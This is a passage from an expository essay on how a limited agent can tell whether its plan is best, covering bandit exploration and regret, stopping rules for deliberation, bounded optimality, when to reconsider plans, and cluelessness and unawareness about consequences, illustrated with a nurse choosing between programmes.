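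All this applies to an agent that learns only from the results of its own choices. Data from elsewhere, or an experiment that someone else imposes on it, could show the agent which course is best.

### What patience changes

The agent with two options gave up after a single failure because it cared so little about later periods. The more weight it gives them, the longer it keeps trying. The table shows the best policy for different degrees of patience. The last column shows the agent's average loss per period compared with an agent that knows from the start which option is better, with each period weighted by how much the agent cares about it.

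| Weight of each period relative to the one before | Lead of failures at which it gives up | Chance of giving up the better option | Chance that it is wrong after giving up | Average loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1/4 | 20% | 0.103 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1/16 | 5.9% | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 1/64 | 1.5% | 0.010 |
| 0.999 | 5 | 1/1,024 | 0.1% | 0.001 |

The chance of error never reaches zero, but the loss becomes very small. In *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments*, Fudenberg and He (2026) proved that the loss shrinks this way in a wide class of problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. As an optimal agent becomes more patient, its average payoff approaches what it would earn if it knew the truth, whatever the truth is.

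Their proof begins with a crude policy of trying every action a fixed number of times, then staying with the one that did best. If the agent has a horizon of 1,000 periods, which corresponds to a weight of 0.999, and tries each action 100 times, the trials take up a fraction of the horizon proportional to 100/1,000, and the error in its estimates is proportional to 1/√100. The agent therefore loses roughly a tenth per period to the trials and another tenth to the error. With a horizon of a million periods and 10,000 trials of each action, both losses fall to about a hundredth. An optimal agent does at least as well as this policy when results are averaged over its own beliefs. The harder part of the proof shows that it also does well whichever possibility is true, including those it thought unlikely.

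The theorem is compatible with the result about advertising because the two address different questions. Kaji and colleagues hold patience fixed and ask whether beliefs reach the exact truth, while Fudenberg and He let patience grow and ask how much the agent earns. Kaji and colleagues show that in their model an infinitely patient agent can learn the truth without lowering its long-run average. The nurse is far less patient than that. If she needs a year to try out a plan and has thirty working years left, she is closer to the second row of the table than to the last.

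Fudenberg and He use two roads to illustrate the effect of impatience. Road B always causes a half-hour delay. Road A causes either an hour's delay or none, and the probability of delay equals the share of commuters who use it. New commuters expect a 75% chance of delay on A. If they value each trip less than a third as much as the one before, they all take B forever, even though A is empty and would cause no delay. As commuters become more patient, traffic approaches an even split between the roads.

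Patience does not help every agent. The theorem requires initial beliefs that are spread fairly smoothly over the possibilities and don't tie one option too closely to another. In Fudenberg and He's counterexample, two options can each pay 0, 1/2 or 1. The agent is 90% sure that A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 0, and spreads the remaining 10% over everything else. In fact A always pays 1/2 and B always pays 1. However patient the agent is, its best policy is to choose A forever. Any payment from A other than 1/2 would disprove the theory it is 90% sure of without its having to risk B, so it waits for one before trying B. A never pays anything else, and each payment of 1/2 makes the agent surer that B always pays 0.

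### Doing well and finding out

An agent can use its trials to get good results along the way or to judge correctly at the end which option is best. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) compares a trial of treatments for a severe disease with a test of skin creams. In the medical trial, every wrong treatment matters because the patients are ill. A cosmetics company can test as many bad creams as it likes, because it only cares about the one it finally sells.

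The company cares about *simple regret*, the difference between the average payoff of the best option and that of the option it recommends after *n* trials:

$$r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n},$$

where *J<sub>n</sub>* is the recommended option. The doctor cares about *R<sub>n</sub>*, the total regret over the trials themselves. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a low guaranteed total regret limits how low the simple regret can be. Suppose that a method keeps its expected total regret below a constant times some function *ε(n)*, whatever the options' success rates. Take any three or more options with different success rates, all below 1. For at least one way of ordering them,

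$$\mathbb{E}[r_n] \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the second best, and *D* is a constant that depends on the options. The theorem has to mention the order because a method that always recommends the first option on the list would sometimes be right by luck.

Because total regret is in the exponent, reducing it raises the lower bound on simple regret. If a method works on all such problems, its total regret must grow at least in proportion to ln *n*. At that minimum rate, the bound is proportional to *n*<sup>−*D*</sup>, so each doubling of the number of trials reduces it by the same factor. If the agent instead tries all the options equally often, its total regret grows in proportion to *n*, but its simple regret shrinks exponentially. A fixed number of additional trials is then enough to reduce simple regret by a given factor,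 however many trials the agent has already made.

Experience may never show which option is best because bad luck at the start can make an agent abandon that option. An agent that keeps its losses low has to give up quickly on an option that has only failed, so a short run of failures is enough. An option that succeeds 60% of the time fails seven times in a row with a probability of about 0.0016, and 500 times in a row with a probability of about 10<sup>−199</sup>. An agent that tries every option hundreds of times will practically never make this mistake, but it spends most of those trials on worse options.

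The conflict is sharpest when there are many trials. Bubeck and colleagues found that with a small or moderate number of trials, methods designed to keep total regret low can also give better recommendations than testing every option equally, because they concentrate on the promising options.

### How many trials it takes

Options that are nearly equal are the hardest to tell apart. Let an agent try each of two options *s* times, with payoffs between 0 and 1. It picks the wrong one only if it underrates the better option by at least half the gap Δ, or overrates the worse one by at least as much. A standard inequality in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's survey limits the probability of each error to *e*<sup>−*s*Δ²/2</sup>. To be right at least 95% of the time, it is therefore enough that

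$$2e^{-s\Delta^2/2} \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad s \ge \frac{2\ln 40}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{7.4}{\Delta^2}.$$

This means 738 trials of each option if the success rates differ by 0.1, and about 74,000 if they differ by 0.01. The inequality gives a conservative estimate, and roughly a fifth as many trials would be enough for options that succeed about half the time. But the number of trials needed still grows with 1/Δ<sup>2</sup>, so a gap ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many.

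Often the agent doesn't need to find out which option is better. If it has 1,000 choices left and the options' success rates differ by 0.01, always picking the worse option leads to only ten fewer successes on average.

The nurse has more at stake. If babies' death rates under two of her plans were 15.3 and 12.5 per 1,000 births, as they were before and after the Tanzanian programme, she would need about 9,500 births under each plan to pick the better one 95% of the time, by the usual normal approximation. In a district with 2,000 births a year, split evenly between the plans, that would take more than nine years. In that time, more than 25 babies would die under the worse plan who would have lived under the better one. In Uttar Pradesh, the two groups differed by 0.2 percentage points. Telling reliably which of two such rates was lower would take about 174,000 births in each group, more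 than the whole trial covered.

### Being right without being able to tell

An agent that never stops exploring can avoid incomplete learning. Suppose it always takes whichever of two options has the better average so far, except in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it takes the one it has tried less often. It makes only 20 of these tests in the first million periods, but the tests never end, so its estimates of both options become arbitrarily accurate. Unless the options are exactly equal, with probability one the agent eventually ranks them correctly and continues to do so forever. Jacko describes a school of bandit research, going back to the statistician Herbert Robbins, that puts this kind of success ahead of all the reward the agent collects along the way. An agent that discounts the future will generally not give up the reward needed to achieve it.

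Even this agent cannot tell when the decisive period has come, because one option could also stay ahead for a long time if the other had been unlucky and were about to recover.

Logicians call this kind of success *learning in the limit*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) explains it with an ornithologist who examines one raven after another to find out whether all of them are black. A bold method answers "yes" after the first black raven and changes to "no" if a raven of another colour appears. Whatever the ornithologist sees, this method eventually gives the right answer for those observations and keeps it. A sceptical method, which never goes beyond the evidence, answers "no" when it should but never answers "yes", even if every raven is black. The bold method does better, but the ornithologist can never be sure that its "yes" is final.

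In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) asked what a computer could decide if it were allowed to change its answer any finite number of times. E. Mark Gold studied the same idea that year. Such procedures can eventually reach the right answer to questions that no ordinary algorithm can decide. For example, in the setting that Madani, Hanks and Condon studied, no algorithm can decide whether some plan has more than a 50% chance of reaching a goal. But an agent can answer "no", keep searching, and switch to "yes" if it finds such a plan. It changes its answer at most once and always ends up right. If the true answer is "no", the agent is right from the beginning but never learns that it is.

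Even this kind of learning can't answer some questions. Gold later considered a learner that hears sentences from an unknown language and guesses after each one which language it is. The
language could be a particular infinite language or any finite set of sentences from it. A learner that never guesses the infinite language fails if that is the true one, but a learner that guesses it after hearing enough sentences can be wrong forever, because the language might consist of only the sentences heard so far. Every sentence the learner hears also belongs to the infinite language, so none can show that this guess is too large.

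Philosophers such as Kevin Kelly have developed this way of judging methods into a general theory of inquiry, which asks whether a method would reach the truth in every situation that might arise. The answer depends on what evidence will come in. The ornithologist keeps looking at ravens whatever the current answer is, so a white one in the sequence will eventually overturn a mistaken "yes". An agent that considers its plan the best until it sees a better one may never discover its mistake, because following the plan may keep it from seeing the evidence. The 100 agents who gave up the better option will receive 0.5 in every period from then on, as they expected.

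## Whether the agent has thought for long enough

Thinking takes time that an agent could spend acting, so an agent that wants to know whether its plan is best must also ask whether finding out is worth the time. *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives an example in which an agent can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. The agent can see the number, so it already has all the information it needs and only has to do the calculation.

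About one 500-digit number in 1,150 is prime. Unless the agent suspects that someone picked this number specially, going for the $200 is worth about $199.83 on average. Testing the number first would let the agent take the $100 if the number is prime, which adds 100/1,150 dollars, or about nine cents, on average. This gain is the *value of further computation*, meaning how much better the agent can expect to do by thinking more before it acts. If the test costs more than that, the agent should skip it and choose without knowing which option is best.

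### A rule for stopping

Russell and Subramanian give a stopping rule for an agent that can choose between several ways of deciding. Procedure *i* takes time *t<sub>i</sub>* and leads to an act worth *q<sub>i</sub>* on average, and each unit of time costs *c*. The agent does best with the single procedure that has the highest value of

$$q_i - c\,t_i.$$

The nurse's records show whether her district is receptive (training saves nine lives a year) or resistant (training saves three, and working on the ward saves four). Suppose that reading them all takes three weeks, and that a one-week sample gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the sample points to a receptive district, training saves an expected 8.4 lives a year. If it points to a resistant one, training saves an expected 3.6, so she goes to the ward. Each week she spends reading means about 0.125 fewer lives saved.

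| Procedure | Weeks | Average value of the plan chosen | Value minus the cost of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training at once | 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Read a sample | 1 | 6.2 | 6.075 |
| Read everything | 3 | 6.5 | 6.125 |

Reading everything is the best procedure, though only just. If it took four weeks, it would be no better than starting at once.

An agent that applies the rule one step at a time, continuing only while the next step gains more than it loses, can stop too soon. Suppose the nurse can spend half a week on a quick check of the records that gives the right answer 80% of the time. Even if the check points to a resistant district, training is still worth 4.2 lives, more than the ward, so one check can't change her choice and is worth nothing by itself. But if two independent checks both point to a resistant district, training is worth only about 3.4 lives and she should go to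 the ward. Together, the two checks are worth 0.22 lives, more than the 0.125 lost by making them, but a nurse who judged each check separately would never make the first.

To use the rule, she has to guess how long each procedure would take, how good a decision it would produce and what her time is worth. If reading everything turns out to take five weeks instead of three, she ends up with 5.875 lives and would have done better to start at once.

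Errors in estimating quality do limited damage. If each estimate is within 0.1 lives of the truth, the procedure the nurse rates highest is at most 0.2 lives worse than the best one, because she can overrate the first by at most 0.1 and underrate the second by at most 0.1. Russell and Subramanian prove a bound of this kind for a machine that learns the quality of its procedures from experience, but they left learning running times and deadlines to later work. Their example is a mail sorter, which gets a new letter to practise on every few seconds, whereas the nurse may face her decision only once.

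Uncertainty about the deadline can also change which procedure is best. Suppose the sorter has three methods of reading an address, which take two, five and seven seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. The slowest method finishes in time 30% of the time, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, while the five-second method finishes in time half the time and is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

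### Close choices

The physicist Edward Fredkin observed that the more equally attractive two options are, the harder it is to choose between them and the less the choice matters. This holds when an agent compares two options by running trials. If the gap in value between them is a tenth as large, the agent needs a hundred times as many trials to tell which is better, while choosing the worse one loses a tenth as much value. The agent therefore runs a thousand times as many trials for each unit of value at stake.

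An agent can spend time on a decision in proportion to its importance, but it then has to estimate that importance and decide how long to spend on the estimate. A rough upper limit on how much the choice matters is often enough. If the nurse can show in an hour that two routes between her clinics differ by at most a tenth of a life a year, she can toss a coin, knowing that she will lose very little even if she gets the worse route.

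### Choosing how to choose

*Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the general difficulty with the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. In the basic problem, *D*<sub>0</sub>, the options are sums of money. But the saver can also choose how to decide, perhaps by building a spreadsheet or following a rule of thumb. Adding these options gives a larger problem, *D*<sub>1</sub>. The saver could also spend time choosing between the spreadsheet and the rule of thumb, which gives *D*<sub>2</sub>, and time deciding how to make *that* choice, which gives *D*<sub>3</sub>. Each reason for adding a level is also a reason for adding the next.

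Thorstad describes the problem the saver faces, which may not be how the saver thinks of it. No level seems to describe the problem completely. The higher levels also look less and less like problems a real person deals with, because the effort of solving them rises quickly and the benefit soon dwindles.

The statistician Leonard Savage had noticed the difficulty by 1967. Expected utility theory requires a person who bets on a remote digit of π to compute that digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" Holly Smith took up the regress in *Deciding How to Decide: Is There a Regress Problem?* (1991). Her later book ranks guides in a similar hierarchy, under which a saver who is sure that spreadsheets are the way to decide such things could stop at *D*<sub>1</sub>.

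### Whether the levels ever agree

An infinite regress can be harmless. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, says that a regress converges if every level above a certain point leads to the same decision. If all further thought about how to decide leads back to the spreadsheet, the saver loses nothing by skipping that thought.

Mongin argues that optimizing often fails this test. His example is a firm that sets its output according to the wage. Suppose its best output is 100 units when the wage is low and 60 when it is high. The firm pays programmers to run its decision rule, and a rule with more possible outputs costs more. On a low-wage day, "always produce 100" gives the same output as the full rule and costs less, and the same is true of "always produce 60" on a high-wage day. So once the firm counts the cost of programming, it should replace the full rule with the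 simpler rule for that day's wage.

But choosing a simple rule to suit the day's wage is itself a rule with two possible results, and the firm has not yet counted its cost. When the firm counts that cost at the next level, a cheaper rule is better for the same reason, and this repeats at every level after that. The regress converges only if the best output is the same at every wage. Thorstad points out that this condition is very restrictive, since it is usually irrational to decide in a way that ignores the evidence.

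If all the simple rules cost the same, though, the firm produces 100 units on a low-wage day whichever level it stops at, and only its recommended method keeps changing. With other costs, the output could change too. Mongin calls his result an argument rather than an impossibility theorem, and accepts that it depends on his assumptions about costs. A firm could also make the regress converge by optimizing for two levels and then stopping, but he warns that this may be very inefficient.

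Lipman asks instead whether one description of the problem could contain every level. The agent with the 500-digit number can take either sum, test the number, buy a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each option raises new questions. For example, the agent may not know how long the test would take, though a computer can do it within seconds. The ways of answering these questions are further options. Lipman proved that adding options in this way eventually produces a set that includes every way of resolving the agent's uncertainty about the options in it.

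The finite levels do not cover every procedure. For example, a procedure could start with a calculation that has infinitely many possible results, and after the *n*th result continue with a calculation from level *n*. It never takes more than two steps, but it belongs to no finite level because it might need any of them. Lipman therefore adds levels beyond all the finite ones, then more beyond those, until the sequence is so long that no single procedure can draw on levels all the way up, and no new options appear after that.

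This shows that an economist can consistently describe a limited agent as choosing its best option, with the whole regress included, but it doesn't help the agent find that option. The proof establishes that the complete set exists but doesn't identify its contents, and the economist, not the agent, goes through the levels. The agent picks the option it *perceives* to be best, and its perception may be badly wrong. Lipman also notes that no procedure in the set can resolve the uncertainty about itself.

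### Judging the thinking and the act separately

Herbert Simon called behaviour procedurally rational "when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". Some theorists extend this idea to choices about how to decide, so that a rational choice at the highest level makes everything that follows from it rational. If it was rational for the saver to rely on a rule of thumb, it is also rational to save whatever amount the rule gives.

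Thorstad objects that this merges judgements that can differ. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 on its own. The right answer is five cents. People take longer over this question than over similar ones without the trap, and feel less sure of their answers, so they seem to notice the risk of error. Checking every quick answer would take too much effort, so a sensible policy for when to check will let some mistakes through. Thorstad thinks people who answer "ten cents" may be managing their attention rationally while reasoning irrationally about the ball. On Simon's view, extended in this way, they would have done nothing irrational.

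A defender of Simon could reply that the answer is simply false, and that people give it up when corrected because they have learned better. But the two judgements can clearly differ when the nurse is right to skip records that would take too long to read, and so ends up with a plan that is not best in expectation.

Jon Elster proposed ending the regress by satisficing, which means deciding at some level to stop deliberating and act. Thorstad replies that a satisficer has to choose a standard and an order of search, and can deliberate about both.

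Thorstad proposes judging each level directly. An act is rational if no other available act has a higher expected value. A way of deliberating is rational if no other way has a higher expected value, once the time and effort of deliberating are included. The effort of building a spreadsheet counts against building it, but doesn't affect how much the saver should put aside. People face only the levels at which they have real options, which are probably the first few. At the twelfth level, the best option may be to do nothing. At the second, people often respond to a feeling of confidence or doubt about their reasoning, without calculating anything.

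On this view, each of the saver's problems has an answer, and nobody has to solve them all together. The saver can stop deliberating at the right point without having shown that it is the right point. To show that, the saver would have to compare ways of deliberating, which takes more deliberation.

### Optimal without knowing it

Bounded optimality also avoids the regress, by judging the agent's entire program. Russell and Subramanian compare it with more demanding ideals. A chess program might be able to find the right move eventually but take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. It could instead look for the best combination of thinking and moving on each turn, but deciding what to think about is often harder than choosing the move. By their definition, a program *p\** is the best if

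$$W(p^{*}) \ge W(p) \quad \text{for every } p \in \mathcal{P},$$

where 𝒫 is the finite set of programs that the agent's machine can run, and *W*(*p*) is the average value that program *p* achieves across the environments it might meet. If a program thinks about its own thinking, the time this takes already affects *W*, so there is no further level to add. And because the set is finite, at least one program must be the best. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold 2<sup>2<sup>26</sup></sup> different programs. One or more of them would get the best average results at tournament chess, though nobody knows which.

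An agent can be bounded-optimal without representing its values or its optimality. Suppose the mail sorter always has six seconds per letter and can use only the three methods above. Its best program runs only the five-second method. This program never compares methods or checks whether it has thought for long enough, but an engineer who knows the three methods can prove that no other program would do better.

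The machine couldn't check this itself between letters, because it has one second to spare and a two-second check would make it miss the deadline. A program that stops to check that it is optimal is a different program, and may be a worse one. The regress therefore casts more doubt on whether an agent can know it is optimal than on whether it is optimal. The nurse's habits of deciding might be the best that someone with her brain and her time could have, even if she could never show it.

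Russell and Subramanian concede that bounded optimality in the strict sense is probably hard to achieve when there are many possible programs. They prove a weaker guarantee for an agent that doesn't know its deadline. The agent runs the best method that fits into one second, then the best that fits into two, four, eight and so on, and keeps the best result so far. If the deadline comes after *t* seconds, one of these limits lies between *t* and 2*t*, and the agent would need less than 4*t* seconds to finish that method and all the earlier ones. On a machine four times as fast, it would therefore do at least as well as an agent on the original machine that knew the deadline in advance and used the best method for it.

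This works because the deadline tells the agent when to stop. If there is no deadline but the agent loses something by waiting, it also needs a target for how good a result to wait for. To set the target well, it has to know how much it loses by waiting.

### When to reopen a settled plan

An agent that has chosen a plan still has to decide when to reconsider it. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani imagines someone who has train tickets and a hotel booking for a trip to see a Broadway musical when a favourite artist announces a concert near Washington. Cariani separates the question of whether to reconsider the trip from whether to change it.

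A test for when to reconsider has to take much less effort than deliberating, or the agent might as well deliberate all the time. It also has to be imperfect, because a test that always predicted the outcome of deliberation would make deliberation unnecessary.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared such tests in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes while new holes keep appearing. Agents that reconsidered only after filling the current hole did best when the grid changed slowly, while agents that reconsidered at every step did best when it changed very fast.

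Cariani thinks that an agent should respond to what has changed rather than to the passage of time. It could reconsider whenever another option seems sufficiently more desirable overall, but working that out may take as much effort as deliberating. Other researchers have the agent estimate the value of deliberating. One of their models estimates it from the agent's average distance to the rest of the grid and the number of new holes. Cariani objects that many other things matter too, such as how many points the new holes are worth.

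Under Cariani's own rule, the agent reconsiders when an option that conflicts with its plan is much better in at least one respect that it can judge at almost no cost:

$$d_i(\text{alternative}) - d_i(\text{current plan}) > \tau_i,$$

where *d<sub>i</sub>* measures how good an option is in respect *i*, and *τ<sub>i</sub>* is the threshold for that respect. The nurse might reconsider training whenever a colleague reports that another programme saves at least three more lives a year, or costs half as much. She would then work out whether it suits her district.

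The rule keeps the nurse from constantly reconsidering, but it can also leave her with a bad plan. An alternative that is slightly better in every respect may be much better overall without crossing any threshold. The rule also doesn't respond to advantages that take effort to see. Cariani considers this right for all but the most cautious agents, but it means the rule might never prompt the nurse to do an hour's thinking that might show her she should change her plan. Cariani calls for simulations to compare the rule with its rivals.

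The nurse also has to set the thresholds. Cariani draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that an agent can rationally keep a plan without reflecting on it, as long as it has reasonable habits of reconsidering. Like bounded optimality, this standard applies to the way of deciding rather than to each decision. The nurse can discover that her thresholds are too low, because she will keep reviewing her plan and leaving it unchanged. But she may never learn that they are too high, because she has no record of what she would have found in the reviews she skipped.

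## Consequences and options the agent has not foreseen

A nurse who reviewed her plan every evening could still weigh only the effects and options that had occurred to her. So far she has counted lives saved in one district over one year. Suppose instead that she cares about all the consequences of her actions, however distant. In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman argued that the unforeseeable effects of an action far outweigh the foreseeable ones. In his example, a bandit long ago spared a pregnant woman on a whim of compassion, and she turned out to be an ancestor of Hitler.

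Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* (2016) that trivial acts can also have effects on this scale. Stopping to help an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and the delay changes which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is born, and everything that child and its descendants do results partly from the decision to stop.

Moore suggested that the effects of an act probably fade with time, but Greaves points out that the number of people affected grows with each generation. One might also hope that the good and bad surprises will balance out. Suppose that the choice between training and the ward has *n* unforeseen effects, each equally likely to favour either plan by one life, and all independent. Their sum *S<sub>n</sub>* is what mathematicians call a random walk, and its average size is

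$$\mathbb{E}\,|S_n| \approx \sqrt{2n/\pi}.$$

With 100 such effects, the sum favours one plan or the other by about 8 lives on average, and with 10,000 by about 80. Training has a foreseeable advantage of two lives over the ward. If ties count as half, training is actually the better plan about 58% of the time with 100 effects, and 51% of the time with 10,000.

### When the unknown effects cancel

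The same effects need not change which plan is best in expectation. For every story in which training leads to the birth of a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which working on the ward does. If an effect worth *v* has the same probability *q* under both plans, it contributes *qv* − *qv* = 0 to the difference in their expected value, and training keeps its advantage of two lives. Greaves thinks Feldman was wrong to demand the full expected value of each act, because only the difference matters when choosing between them.

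Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities that the evidence does not distinguish. The principle can contradict itself. If you know only that someone is about to take a book from a shelf, it gives red a probability of 1/2 when the options are "red" and "not red", but 1/4 when they are "red", "blue", "green" and "yellow". Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. Almost everyone relies on some version of it when a stranger tosses a coin. The stories about dictators also match each other in every detail, unlike "red" and "not red".

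Greaves calls these cases simple. In a *complex* case, there are some reasons to think that one plan's unforeseeable effects will tend to be better, different reasons to favor the other plan's, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. Evaluators count the deaths of young children that the nets prevent. But saving children also affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Governments may also provide less health care when outsiders pay for it. The arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

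### When neither plan is better in expectation

Suppose that foreign donors pay for the nurse's training programme. The district council might respond by spending more on its own clinics, which would save ten more lives in later years, or by spending less, which would cost ten. Working on the ward would not affect the council. If *p* is the probability that the council spends more, then

$$EV(\text{training}) = 6 + 10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 4, \qquad EV(\text{ward}) = 4.$$

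Training is better if *p* is above 0.4, and the ward is better if it is below. But the nurse has heard good arguments on both sides, and her evidence may support nothing more exact than "somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7". Philosophers call such a range an *imprecise probability*. Over this range, the value of training runs from 2 to 10 lives, which is anywhere from two lives worse than the ward to six lives better.

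This is not a tie, because even the smallest improvement to one plan would break a tie. If the nurse learned that the ward would save five lives instead of four, the break-even point would move to 0.45, which is still inside her range, so neither plan would be better at every point in it. A range can still allow a comparison. If hers ran from 0.45 to 0.7 and the ward saved four lives, training would be better at every point.

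Greaves compares three rules for choosing with a range of probabilities. A liberal rule permits any plan that no single alternative beats at every probability in the range, so the nurse may choose either. A restrictive rule permits only a plan that nothing beats at any probability in the range, so she may choose neither. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether she may choose training, because some probabilities in the range favour it and others don't. Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why such choices feel uncomfortable. If only the liberal rule applied, the nurse could choose as calmly as someone picking between two identical apples. But Greaves is unsure how seriously to take the discomfort, since choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people make those choices without being paralysed.

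The nurse could also settle on a single value for *p*. At *p* = 0.5 training is worth six lives and is best in expectation, but at *p* = 0.35 it is worth three and the ward is best. Choosing a value gives her an answer, but if her evidence favours neither value, it does not support that answer over the opposite one.

### Whether there is a fact about the other course

Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, doubts that there is any fact about which plan would have turned out best when all later history counts. Suppose you helped an old lady instead of going to the pub. If you had gone, and someone there had tossed a coin, it might have landed heads or it might have landed tails. Hájek therefore thinks it is true neither that it *would* have landed heads nor that it *would* have landed tails. He thinks the same about which children people would have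 conceived afterwards and everything those children would have done.

Things are not much better if the laws of nature leave nothing to chance. "You go to the pub" does not specify the millisecond at which you arrive, and arriving a millisecond earlier or later could change which children are born and make later centuries very different. A description that did specify the millisecond would not describe an option, because nobody can choose to arrive at one millisecond rather than the next. Hájek calls this problem *clumsiness*. Even an exact description of your movements would leave out the rest of the world, on which the future also depends.

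Some philosophers reply that there are basic facts about what would have happened, much as it may already be true that tomorrow's coin will land heads. Hájek answers that tomorrow's coin will eventually land and settle the question, whereas a coin that nobody tosses never will. Another reply is to hold the rest of the world fixed. If you decline a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, most people would say that you would have won. Hájek objects that any movement you make sends out physical disturbances at the speed of light, so hardly anything near you is strictly independent of it. This standard seems too strict for a coin that lands a second later, but it is more reasonable for births a century away, which tiny disturbances can affect.

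The challenge is much weaker when the agent cares only about short-term effects. If John's blood type determines which drug would cure him, there is a fact about what drug C would have done for his skin, even if there is none about his great-grandchildren. Hájek believes that most claims about what would have happened, including everyday ones, are strictly false, but he admits that this view defies common sense.

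Hájek's own solution is to compare chances. Suppose a psychopath considers building a doomsday device that will go off if a fair coin lands heads. It isn't true that billions of people would die if he built it, but a one-half chance of their deaths is enough to condemn the plan. Chances are also much more stable than outcomes. When balls fall through a board of pegs, nobody can predict the path of any one ball, but releasing them further to the left shifts the whole pile to the left. On this view, the nurse should ask whether training shifts the chances towards more lives saved. The trial in Uttar Pradesh tested for such a shift by comparing death rates, without establishing what would have happened to any particular baby.

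Objective chances may determine which plan is better, but the agent still has to find out what they are. Hájek thinks "clueless" is the wrong word for an agent who relies on her own probabilities instead, if they form a wide range. The word suggests that there is an answer she doesn't know, when it may be indeterminate which plan is better.

### What has never crossed the agent's mind

*Unawareness and Implicit Belief* (Elliott, 2018) describes unawareness as being unable to entertain a proposition, and therefore unable to believe it. This differs from uncertainty because a nurse who doubts that an ambulance would help can still give it a probability, such as 0.3, while a nurse who has never thought of an ambulance gives it none. If she ranks training first among ten plans, she still can't tell whether an eleventh she hasn't thought of would be better.

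She also cannot put the missing plan on a list of things to look into. The economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini showed in 1998 how hard it is even to describe her situation in the usual models of knowledge. They started from three plausible conditions:

1. If she is unaware of something, she does not know it, and does not know that she does not know it.
2. She never knows, of a particular thing, that she is unaware of it.
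3. If she is unaware of something, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

In the usual models, an agent knows whatever is true in every possible situation. By the second condition, "she does not know that she is unaware of ambulances" is true in every situation, so she must know it. But suppose she is unaware of ambulances. By the third condition, she is then unaware of being unaware of them, so by the first she does not know that the quoted sentence is true. This is a contradiction, so no agent in these models can be unaware of anything. Elliott and others have built richer models that allow unawareness.

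The nurse can still know in general that she must have missed something, just as someone who writes a long book can know that it contains errors. But Walker's *Unawareness with possible possible worlds* presents models in which an agent's belief about whether it is fully aware can be false, so the nurse could be mistaken even if she felt sure that she had thought of everything.

### Plans that can always be extended

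Even an agent that could think of any plan might find that none is best, because, as Pollock points out, adding something useful can improve almost any plan. If so, an agent that adopted a plan only when no other plan was better would never adopt one.

Pollock argues that a ban on plans that combine unrelated errands would rule out some good plans. In his example, an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Carrying both at once might damage the springs, so the agent should make two trips if there is time. The ban would rule out this plan because it combines two separate errands.

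How much the lack of a best plan matters depends on how much value extending a plan can add. If the *n*th version of a plan saves 10 − 1/*n* lives, no version is best, but the hundredth falls short of every later version by less than 0.01 lives. If each version instead saves one more life than the last, there is no limit to how far any version falls short of later ones.

Pollock proposes that an agent combine all the plans it has adopted but not yet carried out into a *master plan*, and adopt a new plan if that raises the master plan's expected value. The nurse would judge weekend fundraising partly by how much worse she would train people on Monday. She could then know that a change is an improvement without needing to know whether any master plan is best.

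### Unawareness and the good of everyone

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, uses unawareness to argue for a much more radical conclusion. The argument concerns impartial altruism, the aim of doing as much good as possible for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. It has three premises:

1. To be justified in preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could weigh all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value.
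2. If you understand the consequences too coarsely, you have no basis for expecting either ranking, or a tie.
3. Everyone's understanding of the total consequences is that coarse, because many possible outcomes have occurred to nobody and people can describe others only vaguely.

It follows that nobody has impartial grounds, on balance, for preferring any act to any other.

DiGiovanni argues that we can't assume unforeseen consequences cancel out the way the dictators did, because not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is no reason to think they balance exactly, and because discovering one changes what to expect of the rest. If the nurse finds an unsuspected way that foreign-funded programmes weaken local government, she has some reason to suspect there are others.

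In August 2026 the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do good as effectively as possible, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays. According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the winning essays did not significantly change the minds of the three judges, who included DiGiovanni.

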